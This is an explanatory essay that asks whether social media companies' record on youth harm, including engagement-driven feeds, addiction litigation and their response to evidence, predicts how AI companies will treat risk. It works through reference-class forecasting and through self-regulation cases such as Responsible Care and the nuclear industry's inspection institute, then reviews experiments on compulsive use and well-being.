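# Social media companies' record on harm as a guide to how AI companies will treat risk

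## The companies, their business model and the argument from their record

Social media companies run services where people post text, pictures and video, and where software decides what each user sees next. Since January 2022, families, school districts and most US states have sued the largest of these companies, alleging that their products harm children and that the companies knew it. People who want governments to regulate artificial intelligence (AI) often cite this history, arguing that social media companies restrained themselves for the sake of safety only when forced to, and that AI companies will do the same. The strength of this argument depends on what the products did to their users, what the companies knew and changed, what they ultimately paid, and how closely AI companies resemble them.

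### Four companies and what they sell

Most of the US litigation names Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snap. Meta, the largest, runs Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp. In the third quarter of 2026, its apps averaged 3.64 billion daily users and its revenue was $64.6 billion (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*). YouTube is Google's video service. TikTok, which the Chinese company ByteDance created, is built around an endless feed of short videos, most of them by people the viewer does not know. Snap makes Snapchat, a messaging app popular with teenagers. It is far smaller than Meta, with 493 million daily users in the second quarter of 2026 (AdNews, 2026, *Snap reports 'better momentum' in advertising*).

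Most people use these services for free, and advertisers pay to reach them. Meta (2026) reported revenue of $201.0 billion for 2025, of which $196.2 billion, or almost 98%, came from advertising. Snap depends on advertising somewhat less. Paid subscriptions and other sources brought in $232 million of its $1,716 million in revenue in the last quarter of 2025, or about 14%, according to Snap's *Fourth quarter revenue increased 10% year-over-year to $1,716 million* (2026).

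The link between this income and the time people spend in an app is close to arithmetic:

advertising revenue = users × time per user × ads shown per minute × price per ad

The first three terms multiply to the number of ads shown, which the industry calls impressions. In 2025 Meta's impressions rose 12% and its average price per ad rose 9%, which together account for the 22% growth in its advertising revenue (1.12 × 1.09 ≈ 1.22). Snap also charges for many of its ads by the number of impressions it delivers, and for others it charges a fixed fee for a period.

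When people spend less time in the app, the company has fewer ads to sell. In a quarterly filing of April 2026, Meta told investors that "decreases in user engagement, including time spent on our products" could reduce its advertising revenue. (Engagement is the industry's word for measured activity, such as time spent, clicks, comments and return visits.) Meta also listed the risk that it might choose projects that "do not prioritize near-term user growth and engagement", and named TikTok as a rival that had already drawn away some of its users' attention. Meta matches ads to people partly by using data on what they do inside its products, so time spent can support the price of an ad as well as the number of ads.

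Time spent is a large factor in a social media company's revenue, but one of several. By a crude calculation, if Meta's users spent 5% less time in its apps and nothing else changed, the company would lose about $9.8 billion a year at 2025 rates. The actual loss could well be smaller, since advertisers may bid more for scarcer space and the company could show more ads per minute. User numbers and revenue can also move in opposite directions. In the last quarter of 2025, Snap's daily users in North America fell 5% from a year earlier, while its worldwide advertising revenue rose 5%, as PPC Land noted in *Snap sacrifices user growth for advertising revenue* (2026).

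### How a feed decides what to show

Companies increase the time people spend on their services largely through recommender systems, the software that chooses and orders what each user sees. Meta (2025) credited better recommendations with a 5% rise in time spent on Facebook in the third quarter of 2025 and a 10% rise on Threads, its service for short text posts. Time spent watching video on Instagram had grown by more than 30% in a year.

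When a user opens the app, the software gathers perhaps a thousand candidate posts out of many millions. These are recent posts from friends and followed accounts, plus posts by strangers that people with similar habits enjoyed. The software uses records of past behaviour to estimate how likely the user is to react to each post in particular ways, such as liking it, commenting on it or watching to the end. It multiplies each estimate by a weight, a number that reflects how much the company values that reaction, and adds up the results to give the post a score. The posts appear in order of score. The software records what the user does next, including scrolling past a post, and uses it in the next round of estimates.

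The weights matter a great deal, as two invented posts show. One is a friend's photograph of a new puppy. The other is a stranger's demand that dog owners pay a special tax. The software estimates that a certain user has a 30% chance of liking the photograph and a 2% chance of commenting on it. For the tax post the figures are 10% and 12%. With only two reactions to count, the formula is:

score = (like weight × chance of a like) + (comment weight × chance of a comment)

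| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score when a comment counts the same as a like | Score when a comment counts five times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puppy photograph | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Dog tax | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.70 |

The puppy post ranks first when a comment and a like have equal weight. The tax post overtakes it once a comment counts for more than two likes, and is well ahead when a comment counts for five. The posts and the user are the same in both columns.

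Suppose the user now writes an angry reply. The software raises its estimate that this person will comment on posts of that kind, say from 12% to 16%, and the next one scores 0.90 instead of 0.70. Nobody at the company decided to show this user more quarrels, but someone did decide how much a comment was worth, and the formula treats angry and friendly comments alike. It also has no term for whether the user was later glad to have spent the evening arguing. Engineers can add such terms, for example a negative weight when people hide a post, or a prediction of whether they would say in a survey that the post was worth their time. If the change lowers engagement, the company loses advertising revenue.

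### The legal shield and the lawsuits

For most of these companies' existence, US law made it hard to sue them over what people saw in their feeds. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 shields online services from most liability for material that their users post. If someone posts a lie about a neighbour, the neighbour can sue the author but generally not the website. The law also protects services that remove posts in good faith, so moderating does not make a company liable. It allows some claims, including federal criminal charges and most intellectual property disputes. Because of this shield, lawyers for injured users have built their cases around design claims, which blame an injury on a product's features rather than on the content of posts. They usually target infinite scroll, where the page never ends, and autoplay, where the next video starts by itself. They call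 this addictive design, meaning features that produce use people cannot easily control. Ortutay (2026), in *Big tech's tobacco or opioid moment*, described the resulting trials as a possible challenge to both Section 230 and the companies' free-speech defences.

Thousands of plaintiffs are making overlapping claims against the same few defendants, and US courts group such cases so that one judge can settle the shared questions. Each plaintiff keeps a separate case, unlike in a class action, where a few people sue on behalf of everyone. Since October 2022, a federal court in Northern California has handled the federal suits together as a multidistrict litigation. Clyde & Co's *Meta’s Multi-State Social Media Addiction Settlement* (2026) lists injured users and their families, school districts, local governments and state attorneys general among the plaintiffs there. A parallel proceeding in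 Los Angeles combines cases from California's state courts, and several states have sued Meta separately in their own courts. Many of the school districts and local governments allege public nuisance, a claim that a company's conduct harms a right the whole public shares. Under such a claim, a court can order the company to reduce the harm.

No court could try all of these cases one by one, so the judges begin with a handful of test cases, called bellwether trials. The verdict in a bellwether trial binds only the parties to that case, but both sides learn how a jury reacts to the evidence and what sum it awards, and they use this to negotiate over the remaining cases. The Los Angeles court started with three individual plaintiffs and the federal court chose six school districts, Ortutay reported. The first Los Angeles case, which a 20-year-old known in court as KGM brought against Meta and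 YouTube, ended in March 2026 with a verdict against both companies. Lawyers for more than 100,000 other people have demanded private arbitration with Meta over Instagram.

### The argument in six steps

Set out in full, the argument from this record to AI companies has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Social media products did serious harm, above all to young users.
2. The companies knew.
3. They did not restrain themselves at real cost until someone compelled them.
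4. Accountability came late and cost the companies less than the conduct had earned.
5. AI companies are similar to social media companies in the ways that matter.
6. So no one should expect AI companies to restrain themselves ahead of regulation.

Self-restraint here means a safety change that reduces a company's usage or revenue and that the company makes before a law, court order or settlement requires it. Parental controls that hardly any parent opens would not qualify, and neither would an expensive redesign ordered by a judge.

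The second premise is needed because a company could hardly have acted on a harm it did not know about, so its inaction would be little evidence of its character or incentives. The fourth addresses the objection that AI companies will behave better out of prudence, having watched platform companies suffer serious consequences. The fifth applies the platform companies' record to a different industry. Meta disputes the first premise. Ortutay reports that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, testifying in Los Angeles in February 2026, stood by an earlier statement that existing research had not proven that social media causes mental health harms.

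People who use the argument rarely spell out every step. Many of them also want Congress to pass laws, which goes beyond (6), a prediction about companies. At a Senate hearing on AI in May 2023, where OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified, Senator Richard Blumenthal said that "Congress failed to meet the moment on social media" and now had an obligation to act on AI before the risks became real. He was criticizing legislators, and he assumed that the companies would not have acted on their own. A week later, *To Move Forward with AI* addressed the companies' behavior directly. Its authors, Carlton and Neikrie (2023), worked for the Center for Humane Technology and the Council for Responsible Social Media, groups that campaign for changes to how technology companies operate. They saw history beginning to repeat itself, with "the same players following similar profit-maximizing incentives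 and exploiting slow-moving regulatory regimes". Their case for the fifth premise rested partly on the fact that many of the firms that built social media were also leading the work on AI.

The US campaign group Digital Citizens Alliance states the conclusion most bluntly in *New Technologies, Same Results*, which predicts that AI companies will respond to harm as their predecessors did, and "deny, deflect, and delay". On the fourth premise, the group's *When Move Fast and Break Things Breaks People* compares the fines on social media companies to a $75 speeding ticket for a multi-millionaire. Its *As Tech Giants Weigh AI Decisions That Could Harm Users* predicts that AI companies will likewise "pay billions in fines later if it protects tens of billions in revenue now".

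The law professor Gaia Bernstein applies the argument to companion chatbots, AI products for ongoing personal conversation, in *We Are Rushing Into the Same Mistakes We Made With Social Media*. Bernstein argues that companies such as Meta, Replika and Character.AI now sell these as a remedy for a loneliness that the technology industry helped to cause. Concerned Women for America's *History Doesn’t Repeat, But It Often Rhymes* makes a similar case from the religious right, again focusing on children, and describes Congress as "on the verge of repeating the same mistake". A former Amazon lobbyist wrote in the Santa Monica Daily Press that the industry's line had been "we support regulation, just not this regulation", that it had offered no workable alternative, and that the same companies were now pushing AI in the same race for scale.

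Some people who draw on the same history are less hostile to the companies. Tech Policy Press' *What AI Companies Can Learn from Social Media’s Tribulations* credits the platforms with real improvement, but says that scandals over elections, mental health and genocide "forced companies to take safety and integrity more seriously". That is a milder form of the third premise, in which public outrage can force companies to change, as well as courts and legislatures. In Tech Policy Press' *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash*, a former member of TikTok's safety staff treats those years mainly as experience that AI developers could learn from. Platform safety teams spent two decades learning to handle problems that AI companies are now facing for the first time, and the former staffer worries that AI is spreading too fast for anyone to learn that slowly again.

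## What a reference class can show, and which industries belong in it

Predicting AI companies' conduct from the record of social media companies means using a reference class, a set of past cases judged similar enough to a new case to predict how it will go. The base rate is how often an outcome occurred within that class. If social media companies had faced 20 choices between safety and revenue and had put safety first in four, the base rate of self-restraint would be 20%. Such forecasts work very well in some fields. They are less reliable here because the cases are few, the companies imitate one another, and a different reference class could be just as reasonable.

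### The outside view

In *Beware the 'inside view'*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes how he stumbled on the value of base rates. In the 1970s he assembled a team in Israel to write a high-school course on judgement and decision making. After about a year of weekly meetings, he asked the members to write down privately how long they would need to finish a draft, and their answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, how similar teams had fared. Fox replied that about 40% had never finished, and that he could think of none that had finished in under seven years. He also rated the present team slightly below average. Although Fox already knew all this when he wrote his own estimate a few minutes earlier, it was in the same range as everyone else's. The team finished the book eight years later, and nobody ever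 used it.

Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky called the team's first method the inside view, because its members extrapolated from their own plan and progress. The outside view starts from the base rate, or how similar cases turned out, which the forecaster then adjusts for anything known about the case at hand. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), Kahneman and Dan Lovallo applied the idea to business decisions, arguing that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past.

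Nobody on Kahneman's team was lying, and an executive who promises to hold back a dangerous product may be sincere too. But the promise is still an inside view, because it rests on the company's present plans and leaves out events nobody has planned for, such as a rival's launch, a bad quarter or a change of management.

Transport planners regularly use the outside view. Forecasts of demand for new rail lines are typically 51% too high, according to Collins in *The outside view*, and planners can correct a new forecast using a database of past projects built by the researcher Bent Flyvbjerg. They did so for Edinburgh's tram and London's Crossrail. *From Nobel Prize to project management* notes that the American Planning Association has recommended the technique since 2005, though as an addition to ordinary forecasts. The method suits rail demand because there are many finished lines, anyone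 can compare each line's forecast with its passenger count, and promoters of new lines have much the same reasons for optimism as earlier promoters had.

No database lists the occasions when a company could have given up revenue for safety, and people disagree about which changes qualify as self-restraint. Kahneman called the accuracy of the eight-year forecast a fluke, and said the method gives a rough idea of the answer provided the forecaster has chosen the reference class properly.

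### One company, many classes

Choosing a reference class is hard because any case belongs to many classes. A 60-year-old who smokes and runs marathons belongs to the class of 60-year-olds, the class of smokers and the class of marathon runners, and the chance of living to 80 is different in each. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. But a narrower class has fewer members, and the class of 60-year-old marathon-running smokers from the same town may have only one. In a 2007 paper, the philosopher Alan Hájek argued that the problem arises under every leading theory of probability, not only the one that defines it as a frequency.

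Choosing a reference class is easier when there are many cases to predict. An insurer with a million policies can try several ways of grouping its customers and keep the one that predicts deaths best. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* makes this argument about statistical and machine-learning tools in general, but concedes that they cannot settle which class is right for one individual. Forecasting the behaviour of a few AI companies is much closer to the individual case.

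Reichenbach's rule, which is to use the narrowest class with reliable statistics, gives little help here. The narrowest class containing the leading AI companies is more or less those companies, and their record is short. A forecaster therefore has to widen the class. Including firms with the same owners, staff and investors brings in social media, while including technologies where a rare failure could kill many people brings in nuclear power and aviation. A forecaster more interested in how companies respond to evidence of harm will think of tobacco. Each choice assumes a theory about what causes restraint, and the forecaster needs to defend that theory as much as the numbers.

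### What counts as one case

A forecaster who settles on social media still has to decide what to count. Imagine that four companies each made five decisions, and that four of the 20 showed self-restraint. The base rate is 20% if the forecaster counts decisions. But if each company restrained itself once, a lobbyist could truthfully say that 100% of the companies have shown self-restraint. If one company made all four of those decisions, the share of companies falls to 25%. Counting by harm could give another figure, since a company might act on bullying five times and never on compulsive use.

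Individual decisions are the best unit to count for this argument, because the prediction is about what AI companies will do when safety and revenue conflict. But counting them equally is crude, because a change that costs a company a little revenue would count as much as cancelling a profitable product. A fair count would give more weight to the costlier decision.

How outsiders learn of a decision matters as much as how they count it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that companies made 100 decisions and restrained themselves in 40. Suppose also that 30% of the decisions to press ahead become public scandals, while only 5% of the decisions to hold back make the news, because they leave no harm to report. Outsiders will then know of 18 decisions to press ahead and two to hold back, and will put the base rate of restraint at 10% when it is really 40%. Waiting for more scandals will not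 correct the error, because the new cases will be selected in the same way.

Other filters work in the opposite direction. Companies announce the safety changes they make and keep quiet about the ones they reject. Lawsuits reveal the rejected changes, but the plaintiffs' lawyers choose which documents to show the jury. Selection also affects the study of whole industries. Nash, writing about environmental codes, observes that trade associations have policed their members only in industries that the public considers unsafe or untrustworthy. A survey of self-regulation programmes therefore covers industries that already had a bad reputation. Where possible, the remedy is to list the decisions first, for example every major product launch in a given period, and only then look up what the companies did.

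### Twenty decisions that count as seven

To continue the example with invented numbers, suppose the list contains five decisions from each of four companies, and four of the 20 decisions were cases of self-restraint. If the decisions were independent, like coin tosses, an observer could learn a fair amount from them about the underlying rate of self-restraint. But the same executives, bonuses and investors influence all five decisions at a company, so an observer learns less from the second decision than from the first.

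Statisticians measure this dependence with a correlation, written ρ, which runs in this setting from 0 (no connection) to 1 (every decision at a company goes the same way). With an overall rate of 20%, a correlation of 0.5 means that a company that has shown restraint once has a 60% chance of showing it in another given decision. A company that pressed ahead has a 10% chance. A standard formula converts the 20 correlated decisions into an equivalent number of independent ones:

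effective sample = number of decisions ÷ (1 + (decisions per company − 1) × ρ)

= 20 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.5) = 20 ÷ 3 ≈ 6.7

The 20 decisions carry about as much information as seven independent ones. To turn this into an estimate, begin with a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely before the evidence comes in. Updating on the evidence then amounts to adding one imaginary case of restraint and one of its absence. For 20 independent decisions the estimate is (4 + 1) ÷ (20 + 2), or about 23%. For the effective sample, the four cases of restraint also shrink by a factor of three, to 1.33, and the estimate is (1.33 + 1) ÷ (6.67 + 2), or about 27%. It rises slightly because thinner evidence leaves the estimate closer to the prior's midpoint of 50%. (Using fractions of a case is a shortcut, but good enough for this purpose.)

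The formula assumes that the four companies are independent, which overstates how much evidence their decisions provide. Instagram added disappearing "Stories" in 2016, after Snapchat had made them popular, and both Instagram and YouTube built short-video feeds after TikTok's success. The companies hire from one another, compete for the same advertisers and are all protected by Section 230. If one of them drops a safety feature because it drives users away, the others have a reason to drop theirs. For each of the 20 decisions, there are 15 at other companies, so a modest correlation of 0.2 between decisions at different companies adds 15 × 0.2 = 3 to the divisor, raising it from 3 to 6.

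| Assumption | Effective number of decisions | Estimated rate of restraint | 95% interval | Chance that the true rate is above one half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All decisions independent | 20 | 23% | 8% to 42% | 0.4% |
| Correlation of 0.5 within each company | 6.7 | 27% | 5% to 59% | 7% |
| The same, plus 0.2 between companies | 3.3 | 31% | 4% to 72% | 17% |

Allowing for copying barely changes the estimate but makes it much more uncertain. A reader who treats the decisions as independent can almost rule out that these companies usually restrain themselves, but one who allows for copying should give that possibility about a one in six chance.

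How much this weakens the argument depends on how it is used. Seven effective cases, let alone three, cannot support a claim that AI companies will *never* restrain themselves. A legislator deciding whether to rely on voluntary restraint needs much less evidence, because even at 59%, the top of the second interval, companies would still press ahead about four times in ten. The intervals are also too narrow, because they include uncertainty about the rate among social media companies but not about whether AI companies belong in that class at all.

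### Tobacco

Critics of social media companies often compare them to cigarette makers. In January 1954, as evidence linking smoking to lung cancer grew, US tobacco companies placed a joint advertisement in more than 400 newspapers. The companies promised to put their customers' health above every other business consideration and to cooperate with public health officials. In 2006, federal judge Gladys Kessler found that they had instead spent decades deceiving the public about the dangers of smoking.

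The tobacco record is striking, but it is a small sample. The judge found that the companies had acted together under a common strategy, so their conduct is closer to one case than to half a dozen. Tobacco is also an extreme case. Cigarettes harm people when used exactly as intended, so the only restraint that would have helped much was to sell fewer, whereas a social media company can change its feed and still have a product. If companies are more likely to show restraint when it costs them less, judging other industries by tobacco will make them look worse than they are.

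### Responsible Care

The chemical industry's record is less famous but more useful, because researchers could compare firms that promised to behave better with firms that didn't. The American industry's reputation was already falling when, in 1984, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In 1989 the industry's main trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, made a programme called Responsible Care a condition of membership. Members accepted ten principles and six codes covering more than 100 management practices. The codes required firms to keep reducing their waste, but each firm set its own targets. Each firm also graded its own progress once a year and sent the result to the association. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and in the programme's first decade the association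 did not expel any member for failing to comply.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether the programme had worked. They used emissions reports that US law required from factories, covering 3,606 plants and about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level predicted from its size and line of business.

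Firms that joined in 1990 polluted more than comparable firms that did not. After that, members improved no faster than non-members. They improved more slowly in the main analysis, but the difference was not statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, so the safest reading is that membership had no measurable benefit. Toxicity-weighted emissions across the whole industry fell by nearly 50% over the period, so anyone who looked only at members would have seen a large improvement and credited the programme.

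King and Lenox's explanation is that bad firms may join an association to hide among the good ones if it cannot expel them, and may adopt the paperwork but skip the work if it cannot check what they do. All firms share the benefit of a better reputation, so each is tempted to leave the effort to others. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, makes the same point about failure, which often harms the whole industry more than the firm responsible.

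The results for accidents were different. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 chemical plants between 1988 and 2001. Firms had chosen whether to join the programme, so members might have differed from non-members in other ways. To isolate the programme's effect, the researchers used regulatory pressure over pollution, which affected whether firms joined but which they assumed did not affect accidents. They estimated that membership cut accidents by 69%, or about three a year for every 100 plants. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave a reduction less than a quarter as large. The gap is a reason to doubt the exact figure, but both methods found that membership reduced accidents.

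The base rate for Responsible Care depends on which harm one counts. A possible explanation for the difference is that the same firms, under the same promise, restrained themselves where the harm fell on them but not where it fell on others. An explosion wrecks the company's own plant, injures its own workers and attracts news coverage, while a slow release of toxic chemicals mostly harms other people and may go unnoticed. Neither study tests this explanation directly, but it fits both results.

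In 2005 the association began to require outside certification, which looked like the enforcement that had been missing. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no statistically significant effect on accidents in a sample of 1,136 facilities. These results suggest that outside inspection doesn't work without some further pressure on companies.

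### The nuclear industry's inspectors

Nuclear power has the best claim to successful self-regulation. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By December the industry had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects its members' plants. The national commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies and described its methods. Every two years, about 20 inspectors, some on loan from competing utilities, spend two weeks at each plant and several more weeks on preparation and review. INPO then grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5.

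Once a year, INPO's president gathers the utilities' chief executives in private and reveals every plant's grade. An executive whose plant has received a 4 must explain it to the others. A 5 triggers a shutdown, though no plant had received one since the late 1980s. The grades stay confidential, but INPO informs the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission when it finds serious problems at a plant. By 2000, King and Lenox reported, INPO had twice passed its assessments to the regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case.

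In *Hostages of Each Other*, the political scientist Joseph Rees called the nuclear industry's self-regulation a surprising success. The utilities were hostages of each other because, after Three Mile Island, each knew that an accident at the worst-run plant could turn the public against all of them. Running a plant well also saves money, since recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million, according to an executive at the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) cited in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026). Insurers consider whether an operator follows INPO's practices when they decide whether to cover a reactor and at what price.

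The evidence that INPO *caused* the improvement is nevertheless weaker than the evidence against Responsible Care. Every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO, so nobody can compare members with non-members, as researchers did for Responsible Care. The government was also pressing for safer plants over the same years. The United States has had no comparable accident since 1979, but such accidents are so rare that even a mediocre programme might have gone decades without one. Most accounts of INPO's success rely on people who watched it work, and their testimony deserves weight, but it can't replace that comparison.

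### When self-regulation worked

Conclusions about self-regulation depend heavily on which industries are in the reference class. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws lessons for AI from aviation and nuclear power, which were chosen because voluntary consortia had been key to improving safety there. It concludes that voluntary initiatives can serve an important function. Someone who starts from tobacco will conclude the opposite. Because both selections are based partly on how the cases turned out, they can help explain how self-regulation succeeds or fails, but not how often it does.

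Comparing chemicals with nuclear power is more informative than looking at either alone. Both programmes followed a disaster, and both industries feared for their shared reputation, so that fear cannot explain the difference between them. INPO's inspectors could see inside the nuclear plants, and they had the backing of a regulator that could close one. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", who know enough to spot a failure and have no stake in hiding it. The two later studies of certification suggest that information achieves little without a serious penalty.

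INPO had other advantages that are harder to copy. Regulation had limited competition between the utilities, so a utility lost less by spending money on safety and could more easily lend staff to another. There were also few utilities, and they used similar technology. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* counts 26 utilities at 66 sites, and says the oil industry has many more companies, more varied technology and more trade secrets to protect. James Ellis, a former president of INPO, adds that the institute deals only with nuclear safety. A trade association that also lobbies for its members has a harder time disciplining them.

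Antitrust law can also obstruct self-regulation. *Social Media Companies Should Pursue Serious Self-Supervision — Soon*, by Minow and Minow, recalls that American broadcasters had a voluntary code limiting advertising minutes. The Justice Department sued under antitrust law, arguing that the limit restrained competition, and the broadcasters' association withdrew the code. Some companies may therefore fail to restrain themselves jointly because they fear a lawsuit. Minow and Minow are more hopeful about social media than most people who cite its record, and in 2023 they thought the industry a promising candidate for self-regulation. But the conditions they list for success, which include independent monitoring, the threat of private lawsuits and possible enforcement by an outside body, are mostly forms of outside pressure.

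Even the best case, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), is not an example of companies restraining themselves ahead of regulation, because it began after a meltdown in an industry that already had a federal regulator. The oil spill commission also treated industry policing as a supplement to government, not a replacement. One of its warning examples is a voluntary programme of 2004 in which the Securities and Exchange Commission left the largest investment banks to assess their own risks. The agency's chairman ended it in 2008, during the financial crisis, and called it fundamentally flawed. In another, the government left toxic coal ash disposal to a voluntary plan by the electric utilities, and in 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of the waste.

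The conditions INPO depends on may now be weakening. Camacho reports that nine companies, several of them start-ups with Silicon Valley founders, are building new kinds of reactor in a federal pilot programme, and that only one had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers by April 2026. Some of the others said they might join later. The chair of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has defended plans for fewer government inspections by citing the strength of the industry's safety culture.

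## Whether addictive design harms its users

The first premise of the argument holds that social media products did serious harm, above all to young users. People who defend it often move between four claims, each of which needs its own kind of evidence:

- *People use the products more than they want to.* Researchers can test this by finding out what users would choose in advance, for example whether they will accept a limit on their own use that they can't easily undo.
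- *Using the products lowers well-being on average.* This takes a comparison between similar people who do and don't use them. Ideally chance decides who stops, because unhappy people may reach for their phones more often.
- *The products seriously injure a minority.* Averages cannot settle this. It takes clinical outcomes, such as diagnoses, and some way of identifying the vulnerable users.
- *Particular features cause the injury.* An experiment has to change one feature, leave the rest of the app alone, and measure health as well as time spent.

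A lawyer suing over a platform's design needs to show that its features harm users, but a weaker claim may be enough for predicting how AI companies will behave.

### Time that people would rather not spend

*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) reports a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults. Each participant installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. One group also received a tool for setting a daily limit on each app. Using the tool was optional and earned them nothing, but 89% of the group used it. The group's use of the apps fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks, and its members were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three more weeks. People who were already using the apps as much as they wanted would have had no reason to pay for the tool.

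Other participants earned $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. They reduced it by 56 minutes a day. Six weeks after the payments stopped, they were still using the apps 12 minutes a day less than the control group, which suggests that social media use is partly a habit and that cutting back weakens it.

The researchers fitted an economic model to these results and estimated that, without self-control problems, participants would have used social media 31% less, a reduction of 48 minutes a day. This estimate depends on the model, whereas the falls in use were measured directly. The effect varied widely, with self-control problems adding less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 for 13%. The participants were volunteers with an average age of 34. The researchers guided them through setting their limits, so a tool that people had to find in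 a settings menu would probably have reduced use less.

If the true share is near a third, a company that helped users stop when they wanted to would lose much of the time it sells advertising against. The product could still benefit its users overall, since people can overuse something and still be glad to have it. Allcott and colleagues estimate that overuse costs about $20 billion a year in the United States. They cite estimates that a single platform is worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to its American users.

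Such estimates usually assume that everyone else stays on the platform. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) compares estimates made with and without that assumption. In 2023 the researchers asked US college students how much money they would want for giving up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while their fellow students kept using it. Users wanted $55 on average for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. When the researchers then asked about deactivating the accounts of all participating students at the university, including the respondent's own, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users were willing to pay to make it happen.

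The samples were small (371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users), and many students declined to take part. But even among the Instagram users who declined, 39% said they would prefer a world without Instagram. Students valued map apps whichever way the researchers asked, so a general dislike of phones does not explain the result.

When the researchers asked students why they stayed, they most often mentioned the fear of missing out. Students who stay for this reason need not lack self-control. Staying on Instagram may be sensible when everyone else is there, and a screen-time limit would not help. In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) point out that a company can exploit this by making life worse for people who do not use its product, which increases demand without making the product any better.

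### The dispute over the word "addiction"

Economists call a product addictive if using it now makes people use it more later and they repeatedly fail to cut down as planned. Allcott and colleagues conclude that many people are addicted to social media by that definition. Psychiatrists use stricter criteria, which include continued use despite harmful consequences. The *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*, the main American psychiatric reference, lists gambling disorder as a behavioural addiction but does not list social media addiction.

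The companies relied on this difference at trial. In February 2026, the head of Instagram, Adam Mosseri, testified in Los Angeles that clinical addiction differs from "problematic use", by which he meant spending more time on the app than one feels good about. YouTube's lawyers argued that the plaintiff was not addicted to YouTube and that YouTube is not social media.

The companies are right that the manual contains no such diagnosis, and they also have a point that addiction is often measured loosely. Many studies identify addicts with questionnaires adapted from research on drugs and gambling. In 2020 the psychologist Liam Satchell and his colleagues reworded questions from social media addiction scales to ask about spending time with friends offline, and found that 69% of their respondents qualified as addicted to their friends. But this objection does not apply to the experiment with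 time limits, which recorded what people did when offered a way to restrict their own use.

*Compulsive use*, meaning use that continues against the user's own wishes, is a better term for what that experiment found. It applies without a diagnosis, whether the user is ill or merely annoyed. Mosseri's term "problematic use" means something similar. The main disagreement is over how often compulsive use leads to serious harm.

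### The average effect on well-being

Before the 2018 US midterm elections, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues asked 2,743 Facebook users how much they would want to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks, then paid a random subset to do it (*The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, 2020). Those who deactivated spent more time with friends and family, and more time watching television alone. They knew less about the news. Their well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations, and many continued to use Facebook less after the experiment ended.

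*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a far larger experiment, run before the 2020 election with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. The researchers offered a random 27% of them $150 to deactivate their accounts for six weeks, and the rest $25 to do so for one. Participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious. Deactivating Facebook for six weeks rather than one improved an index of these answers by 0.060 standard deviations, and deactivating Instagram improved it by 0.041. The Instagram result did not meet the researchers' threshold for significance after they adjusted for the many other outcomes they had tested. Several of the researchers worked for Meta, but the academics had the final say over the analysis and Meta could not block publication.

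If 100 Facebook users stood in a line from least happy to happiest, the gain of 0.060 standard deviations from leaving Facebook would move the person in the middle up by about two places. The average change across both platforms is equivalent to about four people in every 100 saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes", with the others answering as before. Psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy and mindfulness improve well-being by about 0.27 standard deviations on average, so leaving Facebook had a little over a fifth of their effect.

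These experiments may underestimate the harm. People who left Instagram spent all of the time they saved on other apps, including TikTok and YouTube, and people who left Facebook spent about three quarters of it that way. The experiments therefore largely compared one app with another. Participants also left while their friends stayed, so the experiments did not test what happens when friends leave together.

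Other considerations suggest that the estimate is too high. Participants knew that they had quit, and some may have reported feeling better because they expected to. ConsumerAffairs' *Social media limits may not be the wellness fix young adults need* (September 2026) described an attempt to repeat a well-known 2018 study in which students who limited their social media use became less lonely. In the new research, young adults struggled to keep to the limits, and those who cut back gained no more well-being than people who carried on as usual.

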